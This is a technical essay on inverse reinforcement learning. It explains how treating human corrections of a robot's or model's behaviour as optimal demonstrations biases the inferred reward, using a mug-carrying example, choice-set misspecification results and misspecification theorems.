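# Biases from treating corrected trajectories as optimal demonstrations

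## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and corrections

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. These methods represent what the person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

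The methods are useful because people can often do a task without being able to specify how to score it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and lane choice. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could confidently specify the right trade-off.

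In the classic setting of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person demonstrates a task from start to finish. Often, though, a machine already does the task imperfectly, and the person only corrects its mistakes. A common practice is to give IRL the corrected behaviour as if the person had demonstrated it from scratch, and so to treat it as optimal by that person's standards. This can introduce biases. Finding them requires some knowledge of how IRL infers a reward and of the different ways it can incorporate corrections.

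### The mug and the push

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues give the simple example of a robot arm carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. A person sees that the mug is so high that it would break if it slipped, and pushes the arm down. Under a conventional controller, the arm yields to the push but returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot's objective was not quite right.

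The whole course of the arm's motion, from cabinet to table, is a trajectory, written ξ, and the one the robot planned for itself is ξ_R. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as the mug's height above the table added up over the journey, or the tilt of the cup. Each feature has a weight, which fixes how much it counts and in which direction. Most of this literature takes the reward to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of features:

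$$r(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals and θ is the list of weights. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that a designer has supplied the right features and that only the weights are unknown to the robot. A robot that penalizes height too little will plan a trajectory that is optimal under its own reward but higher than the person wants.

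A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. A planning algorithm can compute a policy or a trajectory from a reward function, which is why one would infer a reward instead of copying the path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second table further along. Copying the path would not help the robot do this.

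### From behaviour to weights

A demonstration is optimal if no other available trajectory has a higher reward under the person's reward function. If people always gave optimal demonstrations, each demonstration ξ_D would satisfy θ·Φ(ξ_D) ≥ θ·Φ(ξ) for every other trajectory ξ, and IRL would mean finding weights θ that satisfy these inequalities. One problem is that too many weights can satisfy them, and setting every weight to zero always does, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observe in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Another is that people make mistakes, so across several demonstrations the all-zero weights may be the only ones that satisfy every inequality.

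The usual remedy for slips is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational. In it, a person picks an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\xi_D \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi} \exp(\beta\, \theta\cdot\Phi(\xi))}$$

The denominator sums over all the trajectories the person might have chosen, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

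Suppose that the arm can carry the mug at 10, 20, 30 or 40 centimetres, that height is the only feature, and that the person's reward drops by one unit for every 10 centimetres. With β = 1, the model gives the four heights probabilities of 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent. With β = 2, the lowest height gets 86 per cent. Doubling the weight at β = 1 would have the same effect, so researchers cannot tell from one kind of behaviour whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. In practice, they fix β or the overall size of the weights and estimate the rest.

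Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by some amount ε on average, and then find the highest-entropy distribution over choices consistent with that, which adds no further assumptions. This gives the formula above, with a β that falls as ε rises. The model therefore allows for people who do less than their best, but only as random variation in which shortfalls of equal size are equally likely, whichever features produce them.

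With a likelihood in hand, Bayes' theorem does the inference. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior distribution over reward functions and multiply it by the probability of the observed behaviour under each:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_D) \propto P(\xi_D \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

They keep a whole distribution over rewards because a single behaviour rarely identifies just one. They give a four-state example in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same actions. For the mug, there might be two candidate rewards that are equally likely at first. Under the first, the person dislikes height at the rate just given. Under the second, the person does not care about height, so each of the four trajectories has a 25 per cent chance. A demonstration at 10 centimetres has a 64 per cent chance under the first and a 25 per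 cent chance under the second, so seeing it raises the belief that the person dislikes height from 50 to 72 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir apply the exponential to each action in turn, scored by the best total reward still attainable after it, whereas the formula above scores whole trajectories. The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points. Scoring whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Scoring action by action gives one route a half and the other two a quarter each, because those two share a branch at the first fork and split its probability. Work on corrections mostly scores whole trajectories.

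### Why the features come to match

Many systems skip the full distribution and look for the single θ that makes the demonstration most probable. With β folded into the weights, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\log P(\xi_D \mid \theta) = \theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_D) - \log \sum_{\xi} \exp(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi))$$

and its slope with respect to the weights is

$$\Phi(\xi_D) - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid \theta)\,\Phi(\xi)$$

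The first term is the demonstration's features, and the second is the average features of the trajectories the fitted model would produce. The slope is zero at the peak of the likelihood, so the two terms are equal there. The best-fitting reward is therefore one under which a noisily rational person's trajectories would, on average, have the same features as the demonstration. With several demonstrations, the average of their features replaces Φ(ξ_D).

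Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula by starting from the requirement that the features match. Many distributions over trajectories meet that requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy to avoid building in preferences that the data do not support. This choice gives maximum-entropy IRL its name, and the resulting distribution has the exponential form. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for linear rewards, fitting by likelihood and matching features give the same gradient and so the same answer. For non-linear rewards, such as neural networks, fitting by likelihood still works well in practice, but the feature-matching argument no longer applies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, teaches the same exponential form and fitting method.

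Matching is attractive because of a guarantee that Abbeel and Ng had proved four years earlier. If the reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. If the average features differ by no more than ε, and the weights are scaled to a total size of at most one, the average rewards differ by no more than ε. A learner that matches the person's average features therefore does about as well as the person did. This holds even if the learner has not found the person's true weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not find them.

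Fitting the reward matches the model's average height to the demonstrated height, but the most probable height can be different. Suppose the person demonstrates the mug at 20 centimetres. The best-fitting penalty is then about 0.42 units per 10 centimetres, which gives the four heights, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 42, 28, 18 and 12 per cent. Their average is 20 centimetres, yet the most probable trajectory is the one at 10. With height as its only feature, the model cannot represent a preference for 20 centimetres, so the fitted reward represents the demonstration as a mild, noisy dislike of height. A second feature, such as closeness to things standing on the table, would let the fitted reward peak in the middle. A demonstration at 10 centimetres causes the opposite problem, because no finite penalty brings the average down to the lowest height. Only a prior or a limit on the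 size of the weights then keeps the estimate finite.

The formula is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome. When chance is involved, it would treat lucky outcomes as if the person had chosen them. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can reach its goal by a safe road or a short cut that ends in disaster half the time. They recommend a variant, maximum causal entropy, that counts only the agent's own choices. The example of the mug on its planned path is close enough to deterministic for the original formula to be used.

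The method has done well on everyday behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, recorded over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, using features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest route. The drivers chose freely among streets they knew, which is the situation the model describes.

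### Feedback as a choice from a set

People also convey what they want by comparing two options, pushing a machine, or switching it off. Jeon and colleagues describe all of these as reward-rational choice. Each piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. The grounding translates each option into a trajectory so that the reward function can score it. The noisily rational formula still applies, but the sum in its denominator runs over the choice set.

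For example, a person can switch a robot off or do nothing. Switching it off corresponds to the trajectory so far followed by staying still, and doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot had planned. Switching it off is therefore evidence that stopping has more reward than continuing as planned.

For corrections, three of the entries in the framework matter.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | The trajectory it stands for | What follows if the person never errs |
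|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The demonstrated trajectory | It is at least as good as every other trajectory |
| Physical correction | Every displacement the person could have given the arm | The robot's own trajectory, bent by that displacement | It is at least as good as every other bent version |
| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and the improved one | The trajectory chosen | It is at least as good as the robot's |

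The middle row needs a rule for bending the trajectory, because a push happens at one moment and a trajectory covers many. Bajcsy and colleagues spread the push along the path, so that the points before and after it also move while the start and end stay fixed. Losey and colleagues explain that otherwise only one point would move, jumping to where the hand had pushed it. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the smoothly bent path, ξ_H, as the trajectory the person intended. In their model, the probability of ξ_H rises with its reward and falls with its distance from ξ_R, since pushing takes effort. They use this model to derive a rule for adjusting the weights after every push.

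How much a choice reveals about the reward depends on the other options available. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. If a person compares two paths to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, that rules out rewards that favour the rug but doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration also rules out rewards on which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere. A correction is almost as informative as a demonstration, but it gives no information about the goal's value because every possible correction to the robot's path still ends there. In simulations on larger grids, demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

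The person giving a demonstration never sees a list of options, so the modeller has to assume a choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong one can damage the inference. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the demonstration entry requires a very large and possibly infinite set, so it generally cannot be applied directly. Programs instead approximate the sum over the set or shrink the set, as Ziebart and colleagues did by counting only reasonably good routes.

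One can combine several kinds of feedback into a single reward estimate by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own rationality parameter β. For example, *MAVRL* (2026) simulates demonstrations and preferences with separate rationality parameters, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the framework for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

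### Two readings of a correction

A correction here is any act by which a person changes behaviour that the system produced first. The person may push the robot's arm, as with the mug, or take over the controls of a robot or a car for a stretch and then hand them back. *MEReQ* (2024) applies maximum-entropy IRL to such takeovers. A person may also edit an output, for example by rewriting two sentences of a language model's draft. The finished text is then treated as the trajectory, and its features might be length, tone or the number of factual errors. Each kind of correction produces a corrected trajectory, ξ_C. One can observe it directly after an edit, but after a push someone has to reconstruct it from the force on the arm.

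On the demonstration reading, ξ_C is an optimal or near-optimal demonstration. It goes into the likelihood in the place of ξ_D, with every available trajectory in the denominator, and the system's original trajectory has no special standing among them. On the comparison reading, a correction is evidence only that the corrected trajectory is better than the original. The choice set has two members, and the likelihood is

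$$P(\xi_C \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_C))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_C)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}$$

An improved trajectory can be interpreted as a demonstration or as a comparison. Jeon and colleagues discuss a robot-learning method by Jain and co-workers in which people supply improved versions of a robot's trajectories. The original method treats the improved trajectory as a demonstration, though it takes only one small step towards the weights that would best fit it. Jeon and colleagues remark that interpreting it as a comparison is just as natural, and their framework treats improvements this way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same two kinds of likelihood for language models, one for preferences between two responses and one for demonstrated choices. It adds that the second assumes complete information about the options the person chose from.

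The two readings lead to different conclusions in the mug example. Suppose the robot carries the mug at 40 centimetres and the person pushes it down to 20. As before, β = 1 and the two candidates are dislike of height and indifference, which start out equally likely. Under the demonstration reading, a person who dislikes height would choose 20 centimetres with probability 0.24 and an indifferent person with probability 0.25, so the belief that the person dislikes height falls from 50 to 49 per cent. Under the comparison reading, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.5, and the belief rises to 64 per cent. The results differ only because the demonstration reading also counts the trajectories at 10 and 30 centimetres as options the person rejected.

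## What it means to treat a corrected trajectory as optimal

Treating the corrected trajectory as optimal implies that a person who pushes the mug down to 20 centimetres has also rejected a trajectory at 10 centimetres. But the person may never have considered the lower trajectory, or may have thought that pushing the mug down another 10 centimetres wasn't worth the effort.

### Four premises

Treating a corrected trajectory ξ_C as a demonstration from a person who never errs means assuming that r(ξ_C) ≥ r(ξ) for every available trajectory ξ. This assumption depends on four premises about the person.

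Treating a corrected trajectory as optimal assumes, among other things, that the person could have produced any of the alternatives. But someone pushing a robot arm can bend its path only so far, and someone editing a draft cannot add a fact they do not know. People also overlook options. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys the smaller, more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

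Another premise is that the person stopped only when nothing better remained. This is reasonable for a demonstrator, whom the researcher has asked for the best behaviour, but usually nobody has asked this of a person making a correction. They may let go because pushing takes effort or because the result is good enough. Some IRL methods make an even stronger assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relays the criticism that margin methods, the approach Ng and Russell originally proposed, treat the demonstration as clearly best by requiring it to score higher than every alternative by a fixed margin. Given the mug at 20 centimetres, such a method would look for a reward under which 20 scores higher than 10 by at least that margin.

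Treating the corrected trajectory as optimal also assumes that the person approved of everything they left unchanged. Someone who lowers a mug may not have noticed that it is tilted. The robot fits its reward estimate to all the features of the corrected trajectory, so it treats the tilt as the person's choice even though the robot chose it. Finally, it assumes that the person meant everything they changed. Someone who pushes the robot's arm down may also turn its wrist by accident, and the robot would treat both movements as preferences.

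If a person picked the best of all trajectories, they must have approved of what they left unchanged and intended what they changed. The two premises are still worth separating because they fail for different reasons. For example, a person can put the mug at exactly the height they want but overlook its tilt.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a piece of feedback as data plus an assumption about how the data relate to the true reward. Together, these determine which rewards could be the true one. Assuming that behaviour is optimal leaves a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than assuming it is suboptimal, so the robot learns more from each correction if it treats the correction as an optimal demonstration. This helps to explain the appeal of doing so, but if the assumption is false, the smaller set may not contain the true reward.

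### A worked example

Suppose that the mug's height h can be anything from 0 to 1, and that a single weight θ, also between 0 and 1, says how strongly the person wants the mug low rather than high:

$$r_\theta(h) = -\theta h^2 - (1-\theta)(1-h)^2$$

The first term penalizes distance from the bottom of the range and the second penalizes distance from the top. Setting the slope to zero gives a best height of 1 − θ. Completing the square shows the same thing:

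$$r_\theta(h) = -\big(h-(1-\theta)\big)^2 - \theta(1-\theta)$$

The last term does not depend on the height, so the regret at any height is the squared distance from that height to the best one.

Suppose the person's true weight is 0.8, so their preferred height is 0.2. The robot starts with a weight of 0.2 and carries the mug at a height of 0.8, which gives a regret of 0.36. The person pushes the mug down to 0.5, halfway to their preferred height, and lets go.

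If we treat the corrected trajectory as an optimal demonstration, 0.5 is the best height, which is true only for the weight θ = 0.5. Allowing for noise gives the same estimate. The best-fitting noisily rational model has an average height of 0.5, and by symmetry this requires θ = 0.5 for any β.

The same reasoning works for any fraction corrected. Write h_R for the robot's height, h* for the person's best height and η for the share of the distance that the correction covers. The corrected height is

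$$h_C = h_R + \eta\,(h^* - h_R)$$

Each height is the best one for some weight, so one can replace h_R with 1 − θ_R, h* with 1 − θ* and h_C with 1 − θ̂, where θ̂ is the weight the robot infers. Rearranging gives

$$\hat\theta = \theta_R + \eta\,(\theta^* - \theta_R)$$

The inferred weight is the robot's old weight plus η times the difference between the true weight and the old one, which in the example is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The remaining error is (1 − η)(θ* − θ_R), or 0.3. The robot infers the true weight if the person makes the full correction (η = 1). If the person makes no correction (η = 0), perhaps because they were looking elsewhere, the robot concludes that its old weight is the person's.

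The formula is simple because the best height changes linearly with the weight. For other rewards, the estimate may move more or less than a fraction η of the way to the truth. If the model includes noise, the estimate also shifts slightly when the corrected height is near 0 or 1.

After the correction, a robot that plans with the inferred weight carries the mug at 0.5, which cuts its regret to 0.09, a quarter of its earlier value. But the robot now treats 0.5 as the person's ideal, whereas reading the correction as a comparison would leave a range of weights possible, including 0.8.

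### More corrections of the same behaviour

More data normally improves a poor estimate, but not if every correction starts from the same behaviour and covers about the same share of the distance to the optimal trajectory.

Under the noisily rational model with β = 50, heights scatter around the best one with a standard deviation of about 0.1. One correction to 0.5 makes θ = 0.5 about 88 times as likely as the true value of 0.8, if the two were equally likely beforehand. A second correction to 0.5 raises the ratio to more than 7,700. After a hundred such corrections, the uncertainty about θ has shrunk from roughly 0.1 to 0.01, but the estimate is still centred on 0.5.

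Real people would not cover exactly half the distance each time. If the fraction varies, the estimate settles at the value the formula gives for the average η. Averaging removes scatter but not a shortfall that is always on the same side. For a person who wants 0.2, the noisily rational model assigns equal probability to 0.1 and 0.3, because both lose the same amount of reward. Yet someone lowering a mug from 0.8 is presumably more likely to stop at 0.3 than to go past the ideal to 0.1.

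Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of error in general terms. A behavioural model is a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The person's behaviour comes from one such rule, g, and the learning algorithm assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the algorithm settles on a reward R_H that satisfies

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

where R* is the true reward. In the height example, g turns the true weight of 0.8 into a height of 0.5, and f turns a weight of 0.5 into the same height. A person who wanted 0.5 and went all the way would have left the same record as the person who wanted 0.2 and stopped halfway. More records of this kind cannot tell the two apart.

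### The cost in a new situation

A learned reward is meant for situations where nobody has corrected the robot yet, and there the same error in the weight can lose more reward. Suppose the robot must carry the mug through one of two gaps in a shelf, at heights 0.1 and 0.7. Under the learned reward the best height is 0.5, so the robot picks the nearer gap, at 0.7. Under the person's true reward, 0.7 has a regret of 0.25 and 0.1 has a regret of 0.01. The robot therefore loses 0.24 relative to the better gap, compared with 0.09 in the original task. Its old weight would also have led it to 0.7, so the correction does not improve its choice here.

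The difference comes from the shape of the reward. Near its peak the reward is almost flat, and in the original task the robot can choose any height, so its loss is only the square of its error in the weight. In a choice between two fixed heights a and b, with a the better one and b higher, the loss from taking b is

$$(b-a)(a+b-2h^*)$$

The robot makes this mistake when the midpoint of a and b lies below its own estimate of the best height. The loss can therefore come close to 2(b − a) times the error in the weight, which is much more than the error squared when the error is small. With gaps at 0 and just below 1, the robot would lose almost 0.6, more than the 0.36 it lost before the correction.

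The loss can also change abruptly. The robot chooses the gap at 0.1 only if its estimate of θ is above 0.6, which by the formula requires a correction covering more than two-thirds of the distance. The error in the weight shrinks steadily as people correct more, but the robot chooses the wrong gap until η passes two-thirds.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. They argue that no one can bound how badly a robot will perform in a new environment without knowing that environment, so they measure the error in the reward parameters instead.

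*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. With enough data, the learned reward transfers to new dynamics as well as the expert's own mistaken reward would. In the mug example, the expert is in effect a person who wants a height of 0.5. That person would also choose the gap at 0.7, so a learned reward that does as well as theirs is of little help to someone who wants 0.2.

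### Assuming the wrong choice set

The shopper with the peanuts is a case of what Freedman and colleagues call choice set misspecification, in which the robot is wrong about the options the person chose from. They simulated it in four 20-by-20 grid worlds to see how much harm it does. The robot starts in the top left corner and earns 2 units of reward for reaching the bottom right. Some squares contain lava, in varying amounts, and every time step reduces the reward. The robot knows the reward for reaching the goal and has to infer the weights on lava and time from a demonstration.

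In each trial, a simulated person picks the best demonstration in their own choice set. The robot infers the reward twice, once assuming the person's real set and once assuming a wrong one, and plans a path with each result. Regret is the true reward lost by using the wrong set instead of the right one. It can be negative, because the wrong set sometimes happens to produce a better path. Freedman and colleagues also compared the entropy of the robot's two beliefs about the reward, a measure of how spread out they are, to see whether the wrong set made it overconfident or underconfident.

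Freedman and colleagues sorted the errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. A means that the best option is in both the real set and the set the robot assumes, and B means that it is only in the assumed set. The number shows whether the assumed set is contained in the real one (1), contains it (2), or partly overlaps with it (3). There is no B1, since an assumed set contained in the real one cannot include an option that the real one lacks. They left out cases where the person chooses an option outside the assumed set, because the robot would then detect that its assumption was wrong and could fall back on a safe behaviour. For each class, they drew six random pairs of sets in each grid world, or 24 in all.

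| Class | Where the best option is | Assumed set | Mean regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both sets | Smaller | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Both sets | Larger | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Both sets | Overlapping | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | Assumed set only | Larger | 0.228 | Too low |
| B3 | Assumed set only | Overlapping | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set usually did not change the robot's beliefs enough to worsen its path. The averages for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that errors about the choice set cause zero expected regret if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

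B3, by contrast, has a mean regret about equal to the value of reaching the goal, and its worst case was 24.7. In one example, the person had to choose between two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's assumed set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long path with plenty of lava, when the person wanted the opposite on both counts. This reversal can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set.

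With a larger assumed set of the B2 kind, the same choice led to a less drastic error. The robot correctly learned that lava was bad. But the set also contained shorter paths with just as much lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked long paths, and one of the two weights still had the wrong sign.

Freedman and colleagues studied demonstrations, so placing corrections among their classes takes some inference. Treating a corrected trajectory as a demonstration assumes that the person chose from every available trajectory. This assumed set includes everything the person could really do, which rules out B3, because B3 requires the person to have options outside it. If the person could not reach their best trajectory, the error belongs in B2. If they could, it belongs in A2.

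The demonstration reading has some protection against the worst case because the assumed set includes the robot's original trajectory. If the correction was an improvement, the corrected trajectory cannot be the worst in the set. In the height example, suppose a designer instead left out the robot's 0.8 and assumed that the person had chosen between 0.2 and 0.5. Choosing 0.5 would then count as evidence that the person wanted the mug higher, although they had just pushed it down.

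The simulated people in A2 always picked the best option in their own set, so its slightly negative mean regret offers no reassurance about people who stop early. If the person with the mug could have reached 0.2 and had behaved like the simulated people, they would have gone there, and the robot would have inferred the right weight. If they stop at 0.5 with 0.2 still in reach, the error lies in the premise about stopping, which the A2 results do not cover. One could instead say that effort or lack of interest put 0.2 out of reach, so 0.5 was the best height they could manage, and the case fits B2.

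The closest case to a correction in these experiments is a fifth grid world, where Freedman and colleagues gave the simulated person a plausible human bias. The person considered only paths that ended at the "goal", because the word suggests a place to finish. This excluded a path that avoided the lava altogether, so the person demonstrated a long path that ran through some of it. This is also structurally a B2 error, but with a systematic cause instead of a random one. Regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average.

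Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. As the example with 0.2 and 0.5 shows, this is a good argument against carelessly choosing a small set. It also seems to support the demonstration reading, which assumes the largest set possible, but it has two weaknesses when applied to corrections.

First, the advice is based on averages over sets drawn at random, which Freedman and colleagues say is not a realistic model of people. A random set may lack good options in any direction, but a person correcting a robot tends to lack the options on the far side of the correction, so the errors go in the same direction. Suppose the person could not push the mug below 0.5. A robot that knew this would conclude that the best height was 0.5 or lower, which leaves every θ from 0.5 to 1 possible, including the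 true 0.8. A robot that assumes the full range concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Assuming too large a set makes the robot far too confident here, whereas in the grid worlds it usually made the robot less confident than it should have been.

Second, protection from reversal requires only that the set contain something worse than what the person chose, so a small set can be enough. The robot's original trajectory meets this requirement if the correction improved on it. The comparison reading keeps that trajectory and drops almost everything else.

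### How much error in the human model is tolerable

Assuming the wrong choice set is one way to misspecify a model of human behaviour. Several theorems address the more general question of how close the model must be to real behaviour for the inferred reward to be close to the true one.

One standard is that the learned reward must have exactly the same best policies as the true reward. Skalse and Abate show that, under this standard, a model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error. The version of the noisily rational model that scores each action in turn gives the right best policies whenever the real person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best actions most often, even if the person is more erratic than the model predicts or erratic in a different pattern. A stricter standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true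 reward. Under that standard, the only error this version tolerates is a wrong value of β.

The result about best policies explains why the noisily rational model can handle ordinary slips but not partial corrections that are read as demonstrations. A person whose choices scatter around a height of 0.2 will choose 0.2 most often, and the model will infer the best height correctly even if the scatter has an unexpected shape. The result does not cover a person who starts at 0.8 and keeps stopping halfway toward 0.2, because that person chooses 0.5 most often.

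A standard that demands exact agreement does not distinguish small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between rewards. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They prove that the noisily rational model keeps the error below a given limit only if the person always acts as the model would predict for some reward within that limit of the true one. Similarly, in the height example, the person who stops halfway acts just as the model predicts for a weight of 0.5, which is 0.3 away from the true weight. The formula for θ̂ gives this difference for any η.

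Their next, more alarming result is that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee an error of less than 1, the largest possible, however small the difference between the model's predictions and real behaviour. This is because any reward and its opposite can be shrunk until both are almost zero. People with these two rewards care very little, so they act almost at random and behave nearly identically, although their preferences are opposed.

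Such people may matter little in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024) concede in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment, that the proof points to a problem only for rewards close to zero, which are unlikely to be anyone's real preferences. Requiring all rewards to have the same size does not by itself remove the problem, because most of a reward's size can lie in parts that do not affect which policy is better. The problem cannot arise in the height example, because every weight between 0 and 1 gives a reward with the same curvature, and none of these rewards is close to zero.

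The two 2024 papers also show that small mistakes about the world can be as damaging as mistakes about the person. If the algorithm is even slightly wrong about how much people discount future rewards, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the learned reward may have nothing to do with the true one. In one example, an agent moves on a grid with a slippery floor, where it may slide diagonally when it steps right. Two different rewards give the same average for every move on this floor, but on a floor that isn't slippery, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. Behaviour on the slippery floor cannot show which reward the agent has, so an algorithm that assumes the floor isn't slippery may infer the wrong one.

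For the same reason, even a correct model of the person cannot guarantee that a learned reward will carry over to new dynamics. These proofs allow any possible reward. Most work on corrections uses only a few fixed features, so the pairs of rewards that the proofs rely on may not exist there. Skalse and Abate note that such restrictions could remove some of their negative results, but only if the true reward also satisfies the restriction.

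Hong and colleagues' results are mixed. They measure error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters, and the gap between real and assumed behaviour as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their negative theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, a person could exist whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are the ones demonstrated, but for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

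The proof constructs this person. In a simple version, actions range from 0 to 1, and a high parameter means that the person prefers actions near 1. The person's parameter is near 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny region around the action 1, and that action is the only one in the data. Because the region is so small, their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. The robot infers a parameter near 1 from this action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly where the data are.

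Their positive theorem rules such people out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that the probability of an action has a single, well-defined peak as the reward parameter varies. Once a rising parameter has made an action less attractive, it cannot make the action attractive again later. If both the real person and the model satisfy the condition with a constant c, then

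$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter and D is the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's at the true reward. Better models of people then lower the ceiling on the error in proportion. The condition is not automatic, and Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task in which moving up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between.

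To apply the theorem to the half-finished correction, suppose the person's corrections scatter around 0.5 in the way the model predicts they will scatter around 0.2. Leaving aside effects at the ends of the range, both distributions satisfy the condition, and with plenty of data the bound on the squared error is 0.36, whatever the value of β. The actual squared error is 0.09. But 0.36 is also the squared error of the robot's starting weight, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the robot learned anything from the correction.

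Skalse and Abate criticize this approach on three grounds. Two rewards can be close in their parameters and still rank policies in opposite ways. The theorems assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true in practice. And nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds. These are fair objections to the theorem as a general reassurance, but they are weaker in the height example, where each weight has its own best height and the distance between two weights is also the distance between their best heights.

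Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, using demonstrations rather than corrections. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad, they simulated players who misunderstood the physics and players who were still learning. The robot had to infer the value of the goal in the grid worlds and the position of the pad in the game. In each case, small differences between the person and the robot's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

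Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. This resembles a partial correction, since the players' error is a shortfall in one direction. When the researchers blended the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the way people really flew, the error in the inferred position fell. They also kept the model at near-optimal play and blended the human behaviour towards it, and the inference error was again smaller when the gap between model and behaviour was smaller.

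Partial corrections fit this gradual picture better than they fit the worst-case theorems. In the height example, the error in the weight is (1 − η) times the original gap, so someone who corrects 95 per cent of the gap leaves an error of 5 per cent. At η = 0.5, however, the mismatch between person and model is already large, and treating the correction as optimal cannot reduce it because that fixes η at 1 in advance.

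## Anchoring on the system's first attempt

Two people each push the robot's mug down from a height of 0.8 to 0.5, though each would have chosen 0.2 if they had carried it themselves. One has a tired arm and settles for an improvement. The other sees the mug at 0.5 and thinks it is now at the right height. The corrections are identical, so if we treat them as optimal demonstrations, we infer that 0.5 is the ideal height for both people.

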